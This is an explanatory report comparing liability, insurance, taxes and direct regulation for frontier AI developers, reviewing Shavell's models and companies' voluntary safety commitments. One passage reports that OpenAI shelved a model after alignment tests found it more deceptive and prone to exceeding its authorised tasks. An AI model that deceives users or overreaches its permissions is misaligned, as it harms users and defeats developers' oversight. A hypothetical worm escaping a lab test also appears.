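# Incentives or Direct Regulation: Managing the Risks of Advanced AI

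## What are the ways of making AI companies careful?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Their models write software, help with scientific research and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities can do damage, since a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can also find them for a thief.

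Governments have two broad ways of getting AI companies to take care. They can use incentives, which leave a company free to choose its conduct but change what each choice costs or earns, as a fuel tax does for drivers. Or they can regulate directly by requiring, licensing, capping or forbidding conduct before any harm occurs, as they do with speed limits.

### Why a developer may take too much risk

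An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who carry out an activity. Factory smoke is the usual example, where the owner keeps the profit and the neighbours breathe the smoke. Weil (2025) applies the idea to AI in *The Case for AI Liability*. Developers and their customers keep the revenue, the cost savings and the competitive advantage, while many of the costs of a failure fall on third parties. An unhappy customer can switch to a competitor, but if an AI agent empties the bank account of someone who never did business with the developer, that person has no such option.

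Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this with one developer and a population of households. Households will pay less for an AI product if they expect it to harm them. The harm to everyone else grows with the number of users, but buyers don't take it into account, so it isn't reflected in the developer's revenue. As a result, the developer's choices about testing and release differ from what would be best for society. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic about the harm than other people, which widens the gap.

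Internalising a cost means making whoever creates it bear it. AI developers already internalise some of the risk, because their staff are exposed to it like everyone else and a scandal loses them customers. But if a disaster hurt millions of people, a company's owners and staff would suffer only a small part of the loss, though they would have kept the profit from taking the risk. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives three further reasons why frontier developers spend too little on safety: they could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, they are racing each other, and regulation moves more slowly than the technology.

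AI development also has positive externalities. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that developers cannot charge for some of the benefits they bring society, so making them pay for every harm could lead to too little AI development. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, similarly calls safety research a public good: everyone gains from a safety breakthrough, but the company that paid for it captures little of the gain, so most companies do less of this research than they should.

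### The range of instruments

The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What it involves | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company makes promises about its own conduct | The company | Before |
| Disclosure | The company reports its risks, tests and accidents | The company, with outsiders watching | Mostly before; accident reports come after |
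| Subsidies and prizes | A government or donor pays for safety work | The company; the payer chooses what to reward | Before |
| Liability | Injured people sue for compensation | The company under strict liability; courts set the standard of care under negligence | After, though the prospect of paying works earlier |
| Compulsory insurance | The company must buy cover for harm to others | The company, at the insurer's price | Premiums before, payouts after |
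| Taxes | The company pays for the harm officials expect | The company, at the government's price | Before |
| Safety standards | The law prescribes precautions | Legislature or regulator | Before |
| Licensing | The company needs permission to train or release a model | Regulator, case by case | Before |
| Caps | The law limits computing power or estimated risk | Legislature or regulator, for all companies at once | Before |
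| Prohibition | The law forbids the activity | Legislature, or several governments by treaty | Before |

Voluntary commitments need no legislation, but they aren't binding. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one careless company puts competitive pressure on the others to relax too. Disclosure can be voluntary or compulsory. In a statement about a panel discussion on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting. Compulsory reporting still lets a company decide how much risk to run, but it gives regulators, insurers and courts information they can use. Prizes make safety work pay better without making danger more expensive, which is why Weil suggests them for research that liability alone would not bring about.

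Liability, insurance and taxes all put a price on risk. Which one fits depends partly on how the harm spreads. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil contrasts a car accident with pollution. Someone hit by a car has one large injury and an obvious defendant, so a lawsuit works well. Pollution does a little harm to each of many people, who can't sensibly all sue, so a tax works better. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others a Pigouvian tax.

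Compulsory insurance makes companies pay regular premiums now for damages a court might award later. The blog post *foom liability* proposes that the most ambitious AI companies carry cover for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that becomes powerful very fast.) The post's author first thought liability for this risk would amount to a near-total ban, but came to prefer it to a pause or a ban. So the order in the table is only rough, because a large enough premium can stop a project that a lenient licensing office would have approved.

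Under safety standards, the government decides which precautions are worth having. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required test even if nothing went wrong, whereas a private plaintiff has to wait for an injury. Licensing goes further, since the company may not begin until an official agrees. Weil compares this to the approval of new drugs by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Guerreiro and colleagues favour a two-stage version. The regulator first either allows immediate release or orders a trial on a limited group of users. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the product may be released to everyone or must be withdrawn.

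Caps set numerical limits on what companies may do. A compute cap limits the computation used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations). A risk ceiling limits the estimated chance of catastrophe that a developer may create in a given period. A prohibition bans an activity outright. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international ban on frontier AI with monitoring and strict enforcement.

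A ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, has to define what it prohibits. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises drafts that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because a court could apply that definition only once it was too late. The essay proposes precise thresholds on concrete precursors, as in nuclear treaties. In practice, a workable ban would then look much like a very low cap.

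In arguments about AI, people often use "nudging firms" loosely to cover every measure that leaves the final choice to the company, including damages large enough to bankrupt it. This can mislead, because the term has a narrower meaning in behavioural economics. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) quotes the original definition by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, which says a nudge changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Reminders and satnavs are nudges in this sense. *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (Sunstein, 2016) explains that subsidies, taxes and fines are not.

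### How a lawsuit works

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Tort law already covers AI developers without a new statute. van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company testing what its new model can do. Researchers prompt the model to write a sophisticated computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. If one victim, a hospital, sues for negligence (liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care), it has to prove four things.

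The first is duty. Everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger, so the hospital should be able to show this easily. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and concludes that the customer would have no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine.

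The next element is breach, which means that the developer took less than reasonable care. For example, it may have run the test on internet-connected machines that it could easily have disconnected. To decide this, judges and juries look at expert opinion, industry practice and any safety statute the company broke.

Then the hospital must show causation, meaning that the developer's carelessness led to the failure of the hospital's computers. This can be hard with AI. A person whose bank password is stolen may never find out that an AI system helped the thief. Courts may also excuse a developer if the injury was unforeseeable, or if a third party misused the model in an unforeseeable way.

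The last element is damages, the loss for which the court orders payment. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation for the injury, when the conduct was especially reckless. The two sides settle most viable claims before judgment.

Suppose the developer took every reasonable precaution and the worm escaped anyway. The hospital would get nothing under negligence law, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay, because the hospital would not need to prove carelessness. American courts reserve strict liability for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to add frontier AI development to the list, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to lengthen it.

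According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is for now the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability, which is stricter in some respects, might also apply. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and let product liability claims over it proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. The parties have since agreed to settle, so the case will not produce a final ruling that could guide other courts.

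### What liability does to a safety budget

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses a small example to show how liability changes spending on care. If we apply it to the worm, an escape would do $100 million of damage. With no precautions, the chance of an escape is 15%. Spending $3 million lowers it to 10%, and spending $6 million lowers it to 8%. The expected harm is the chance of an escape multiplied by the damage.

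| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, no liability | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Society's total cost is lowest, at 13, when the developer takes moderate care, which costs the developer 3. A developer that faces no liability does best by spending nothing on care. Strict liability makes the developer's costs the same as society's, so the developer chooses moderate care. Negligence liability leads to the same choice if courts set moderate care as the standard, because the developer then avoids liability by spending 3 and gains nothing by spending more.

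A company generally spends on safety until another dollar saves it less than a dollar in expected payments. In this example, the first 3 saves 5 and the next 3 would save only 2, so the company stops at 3. It chooses its spending *x* to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending and *h* is the harm. The best outcome under this rule still leaves a one-in-ten chance of the accident. The calculation also assumes that the developer can pay the 100.

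The two rules lead to the same spending on care, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to run the test. Moderate care still leaves 10 of expected harm, which the developer pays for under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence. Suppose the test is worth 8 to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence it costs the developer 3, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability it costs 13, so the developer drops it, which is the right decision for society. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes this as the difference between the level of care and the level of activity. The rules differ in the same way for anything else that courts find hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development, which is Shavell's example.

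Weil thinks this matters a great deal for AI. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger or a smaller car would have done. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way, asking whether the company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the model. Strict liability would make the company consider the potential harm when deciding whether to build it, and would be easier for courts to apply because they would only need to measure the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability can discourage useful releases, because the developer would pay for a model's harms while most of the benefits went to other people. If the test in the example were worth another 20 to hospitals that later patched their systems, strict liability would stop it even though it would benefit society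 overall.

### The two positions

One position is that governments should mainly make AI companies pay for the harms and risks they create, because the companies know their own systems best and will then work out which precautions are worth taking. The other is that governments must set requirements and limits before harm occurs, because promises and payments are too weak for harms that could exceed any company's assets, come without warning or be irreversible.

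Few people want only one instrument. Weil argues for liability but would turn to FDA-style approval if small accidents that reveal larger dangers proved rare. Ramakrishnan considers regulation before harm "urgently required" but also defends negligence law as part of the system. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some liability makes sense "on the way" but won't remove the incentives to race for superintelligence, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

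## How well have companies kept safety promises that nobody enforces?

Leading AI companies made their first major safety promises to a government in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody was responsible for checking that they did, and they faced no penalty for ignoring the commitments.

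At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made a second set of voluntary promises. Each promised to publish a framework setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. In the extreme case, a company that couldn't keep a model below that level would not develop or deploy it.

### What companies could show for the White House commitments

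Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, counting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

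The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, meeting 4 (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%, so most frontier developers did better than the overall average.

Some of the individual indicators tell more than the averages:

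| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
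| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score in the top row to market forces. This makes sense, because a company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it. Most of the promises in the lower rows don't attract customers.

The worst result was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies had nothing to show here. (The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be the right one: if only five companies scored at all, and none met more than two of the three indicators, the average can't exceed 21%.)

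These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. Apart from the public reporting commitment, the companies never promised to publish evidence. The scoring was also generous in places. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

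The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, since companies may have done much of this anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling catastrophic risks. It was more specific than the White House commitments and potentially much more expensive to keep. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the policy required Anthropic to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level.

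According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

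Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to implement to manage the risks adequately. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but does not promise to carry them all out alone.

Anthropic gave up a limit on its own conduct but took on more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, such as research into much stronger information security. It describes these as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

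Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. One was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

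Another reason was that governments had moved slowly and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth, although Anthropic had hoped they would act as the dangers became clearer. The last reason was that it might be impossible for any company to meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic pointed to a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

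Anthropic gave competition as one reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

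Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the levels at which its promise would have become hard to keep, so strictly speaking it withdrew the promise rather than broke it. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. The distinction probably doesn't matter much to someone who was relying on the pause. The policy is also easy to change again, and Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

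Unenforced promises still seem to have been worth something. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has applied these safeguards since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some governments have since required such frameworks by law. Anthropic is assessing itself here, but the frameworks and filters do exist. Anthropic says it could build these safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", and it dropped the promise when it expected the next steps to be much harder.

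### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) while racing to achieve it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff after it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

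*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety cited the dropped commitment to pause and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

A list of famous names is weak evidence about how a company behaves, and one of the signatories, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a rival. The word "quietly" also seems unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. But Anthropic's own account matches the claim that it weakened its pledges.

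Anthropic's public defence has been general and doesn't address the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a spokesperson who described the aim as "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and said Anthropic remained true to its vision.

Two days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive described how this race is meant to work (Amodei, 2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". The loss of talented staff serves the same purpose as a fine under regulation. Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

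### Two delays in autumn 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

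OpenAI applied its own standards even when that meant giving up a planned release. However, it may not have given up much. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and an assistant that deceives its users is also a bad product. In this case, protecting everyone else's safety mostly served the company's commercial interest too.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary work on product quality. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

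Readers can't easily check how much of a sacrifice this was. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

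Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), but Amodei had announced several other measures at the same time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later because of the delay, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group used its computer model of how AI progress accelerates as AI systems do more of the research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

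The number is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing AI models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the postponed run can presumably use them.

Another measure in Amodei's essay helps show why. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each wait is shorter than six weeks, but it recurs with every new model and slows the process that drives the acceleration.

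Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same computer model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence that the computer model is right.

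The model comes with a forecast, given in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that AI will probably be able to take over AI research entirely during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If large training runs matter more to progress than the group assumes, Anthropic's delay slowed progress by more than three days.

The delay set Anthropic back roughly six weeks against its rivals and gave the rest of the world three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. A company can therefore fall well behind its rivals without slowing the field much. Neither figure measures the benefit Amodei gave as the reason for the delay, which was better security and alignment. If the extra work prevents a theft of the model's weights, the delay will have been worth far more than three days.

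### Vague wording, no enforcement, or pressure from rivals?

Vague wording causes some of the trouble. It's hard to say, for example, what would count as breaking a promise to "protect children". Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations, and the team calls ambiguous wording a core source of the disagreement.

But companies did worst on protecting model weights, a fairly concrete promise, although secrecy may explain part of the low score. Anthropic's promise to pause was also fairly definite, but the company withdrew it. The problem was that nobody could tell for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. Better drafting wouldn't have solved this, and a law with the same thresholds would have the same problem.

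We can learn little from this record about how much the lack of enforcement mattered, because none of these promises carried a legal penalty. A proper test would need similar companies making the same promise, some with a penalty and some without. Laws that make safety policies binding are still new, and Wang and colleagues found little evidence either way on whether mandatory rules work better than voluntary ones. Anthropic could drop its promise and face only some bad publicity because there was no penalty, but we can't tell from this whether a fine would have changed the decision, or how large it would have had to be.

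The evidence that rivals were responsible comes mostly from Anthropic, and a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has a motive to blame its competitors. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits van der Merwe and colleagues' worry about careless rivals.

The two autumn delays show that companies can still be cautious for a few weeks despite this pressure. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic felt able to slow down because Chinese companies were falling behind and OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time. If that guess is right, Anthropic's delay supports the rivalry explanation, because the company was careful when competitive pressure eased.

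Neither company has lost its place among the leaders because of its delay, so the delays are weak evidence of what a developer would do if keeping a promise meant falling a year behind. The closest evidence is Anthropic's decision in February to give up the promise in advance.

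## When does economic theory favour liability, and when regulation?

A government that wants more than promises can let injured people sue careless companies, or it can make safety rules and punish companies that break them. Economists have compared the two since the 1980s, mostly with factories, medicines and toxic waste in mind. The standard account is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a law journal the following year. Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, picks out four things that should decide the choice:

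- Who knows more about the risk? Liability lets the company choose its own precautions, so it works well when the company understands the danger better than officials do.
- Could the company pay for all the harm? If not, it has no financial reason to worry about the part it can't pay.
- Would anyone sue? A company that expects to escape a lawsuit has less reason to take care.
- What does the system cost to run? Courts start work only after an accident, while inspectors cost money every year.

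Liability is well suited to a case where someone chops down a tree in their garden and it lands on the neighbour's garage. The owner knows the tree better than any official does and can probably pay for a garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Liability is less well suited to a dam, because its collapse could easily cost more than its owner has. It is also less well suited to asbestos, because the cancer may appear decades later and the victim may not be able to show where it came from.

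These examples come from a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). Shavell thinks the law roughly follows this pattern, though interest groups also influence it.

### Why using both can beat using either

The companion paper turns the argument into a model in which each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across all companies. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone. Its best choice is the standard that suits the average company, which leads safer companies to spend too much on care and more dangerous ones to spend too little.

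Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk, but it may not expect to pay for all the harm. Society wants the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident, *y* is the company's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. If a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full, the two formulas are the same and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the company takes too little care.

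Shavell gives an example in which companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally likely. If the regulator acts alone, it should make every company spend $86.12 on care. The results with liability depend on how much the companies own and how likely a lawsuit is:

| Each company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument if used alone | Best compulsory minimum if used together | Companies the minimum affects |
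|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those that would cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All of them |

In the top two rows, both instruments together work better than either alone. The threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the regulator's minimum, so the regulator can lower that minimum and stop overburdening the safest ones. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing because it would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only about $80, which is less than the regulator already requires.

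### When the company can't pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay in full for the harm it might cause. To illustrate how large the effect can be, using made-up figures, suppose an AI model has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $0.4 billion would halve that chance. Suppose also that the developer has $50 billion in assets and that victims would certainly sue and win.

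| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe | 0.2% | 0.1% | |
| Expected harm to society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Developer's expected payments | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |

The precaution would cost $0.4 billion and reduce expected harm by $1 billion, so society would benefit from it. But the developer would save only $0.05 billion, so it doesn't take the precaution. It would need $400 billion in assets to break even.

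Those figures assume strict liability. Shavell points out that the problem is somewhat milder under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care then owes nothing. If courts treated skipping this precaution as negligent, taking it would save the developer all of its expected payments, so a developer with assets of $200 billion or more would take it. A developer with $50 billion still would not, because it would spend $0.4 billion to avoid an expected $0.1 billion in payments.

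A judgment-proof company will also take on projects it should drop. Without the precaution, this model does $2 billion of expected harm, but the developer goes ahead if it expects to earn more than $0.1 billion. Such a company has little reason to buy full insurance either, because it would be paying premiums to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. (Compulsory insurance and taxes on expected harm are possible remedies.)

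Even the largest technology companies, worth more than $400 billion on the stock market, might not take the precaution. A company's shares would fall sharply after it caused a trillion-dollar disaster, and the victims could collect only what was left. A parent company may also be able to protect itself by putting the risky work in a subsidiary.

### When nobody knows what the court will want

Shavell's reasons for combining liability and regulation no longer apply if companies can always pay and victims always sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason that applies even then, which is that it is hard to predict what a court will count as reasonable care. They used it to explain why governments often combine the two, although economists had usually treated them as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper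 to run. New medicines, for example, need approval before sale and can still lead to lawsuits afterwards.

The escaped computer worm from the first section can show how this works. Care there cost $0, $3 million or $6 million and left $15 million, $10 million or $8 million of expected harm, and the middle level was best for society. Now suppose the developer has to guess how a negligence case would go:

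| Care | Expected cost if the court is fairly predictable | Expected cost if the verdict is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 (certain to lose) | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 7 (40% chance of losing) | 8 |
| High | 6 (certain to win) | 10 |

If the court is fairly predictable, the developer takes high care because the extra $3 million removes any chance of losing, even though this is more care than society needs. If the verdict is nearly random, care does little to protect the developer in court, so the developer takes none. In a 1987 working paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen prove the general result that slight uncertainty about the legal standard makes companies too careful and great uncertainty makes them too careless. Their example of great uncertainty is genetic engineering, which was new at the time.

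A compulsory minimum level of care makes careless companies behave better but overcautious ones behave worse. Where it helps, the regulator should set it below the ideal level of care, because companies will assume that courts want more than the minimum and go beyond it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the 1990 article, completed the proof by adding an assumption.

D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, give a further reason for using both liability and regulation. Negligence liability alone works badly when money can't fully compensate for the harm, as with death or serious injury, and victims can affect their own exposure to the danger.

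Liability verdicts on frontier AI seem hard to predict. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that there is little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, and that American states may differ in how they treat the misuse of a model. Published standards could make verdicts more predictable. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in American negligence cases, because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done.

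### Who knows more about frontier AI?

Developers know more than officials about their own models, and they know it earlier. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that some of this knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires developers to share information. Some harms appear only after people start using a system, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated rules can't reliably anticipate them.

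Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a regulator has to judge how dangerous a system is before anything has gone wrong, while a jury judges after a particular failure, which is itself evidence about the danger. Weil also expects strict liability to push companies to discover new precautions, whereas rules would only enforce well-established ones.

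The difference in knowledge between companies and regulators favours liability, but less than it first appears. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell companies apart. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a regulator could examine each one and set different requirements for each.

Developers may also know more than officials but still not know enough. Weil accepts that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Shavell considers a version of the model in which the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best compulsory minimum is $70 when companies judge that part of the danger correctly. It rises to $81 when they underestimate it by $10,000 and falls to zero when they overestimate it by the same amount. Evidence that AI companies underestimated the danger would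 give a government a reason for stricter rules, even though the companies knew their own systems better.

Ramakrishnan raises a more serious problem, which is that an internal test showing that a model is dangerous can later help a plaintiff prove that the developer was careless. The threat of lawsuits may therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which everyone else depends on them to do. The case for liability rests on developers' knowledge of the risks, and liability would reduce that knowledge if this prediction is right. The prediction is based on developers' incentives, not on a measured effect. Ramakrishnan concludes that officials or neutral experts must check that developers are looking for the risks.

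### Could developers pay, and would anyone sue?

Economic theory favours regulation for the largest harms because companies may be unable to pay for them, and the two sides mostly agree on the facts. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that lawsuits can't make a company take proper care to prevent harms that exceed what it can pay. They add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for requiring government approval of frontier models, makes the same point about damages that would bankrupt a developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that in the extreme case, nobody would be left alive to pay.

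Weil agrees that a court couldn't enforce compensation for such a catastrophe. The dispute is over whether courts can solve the problem by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Weil thinks they can, and so puts liability at the centre of AI policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two.

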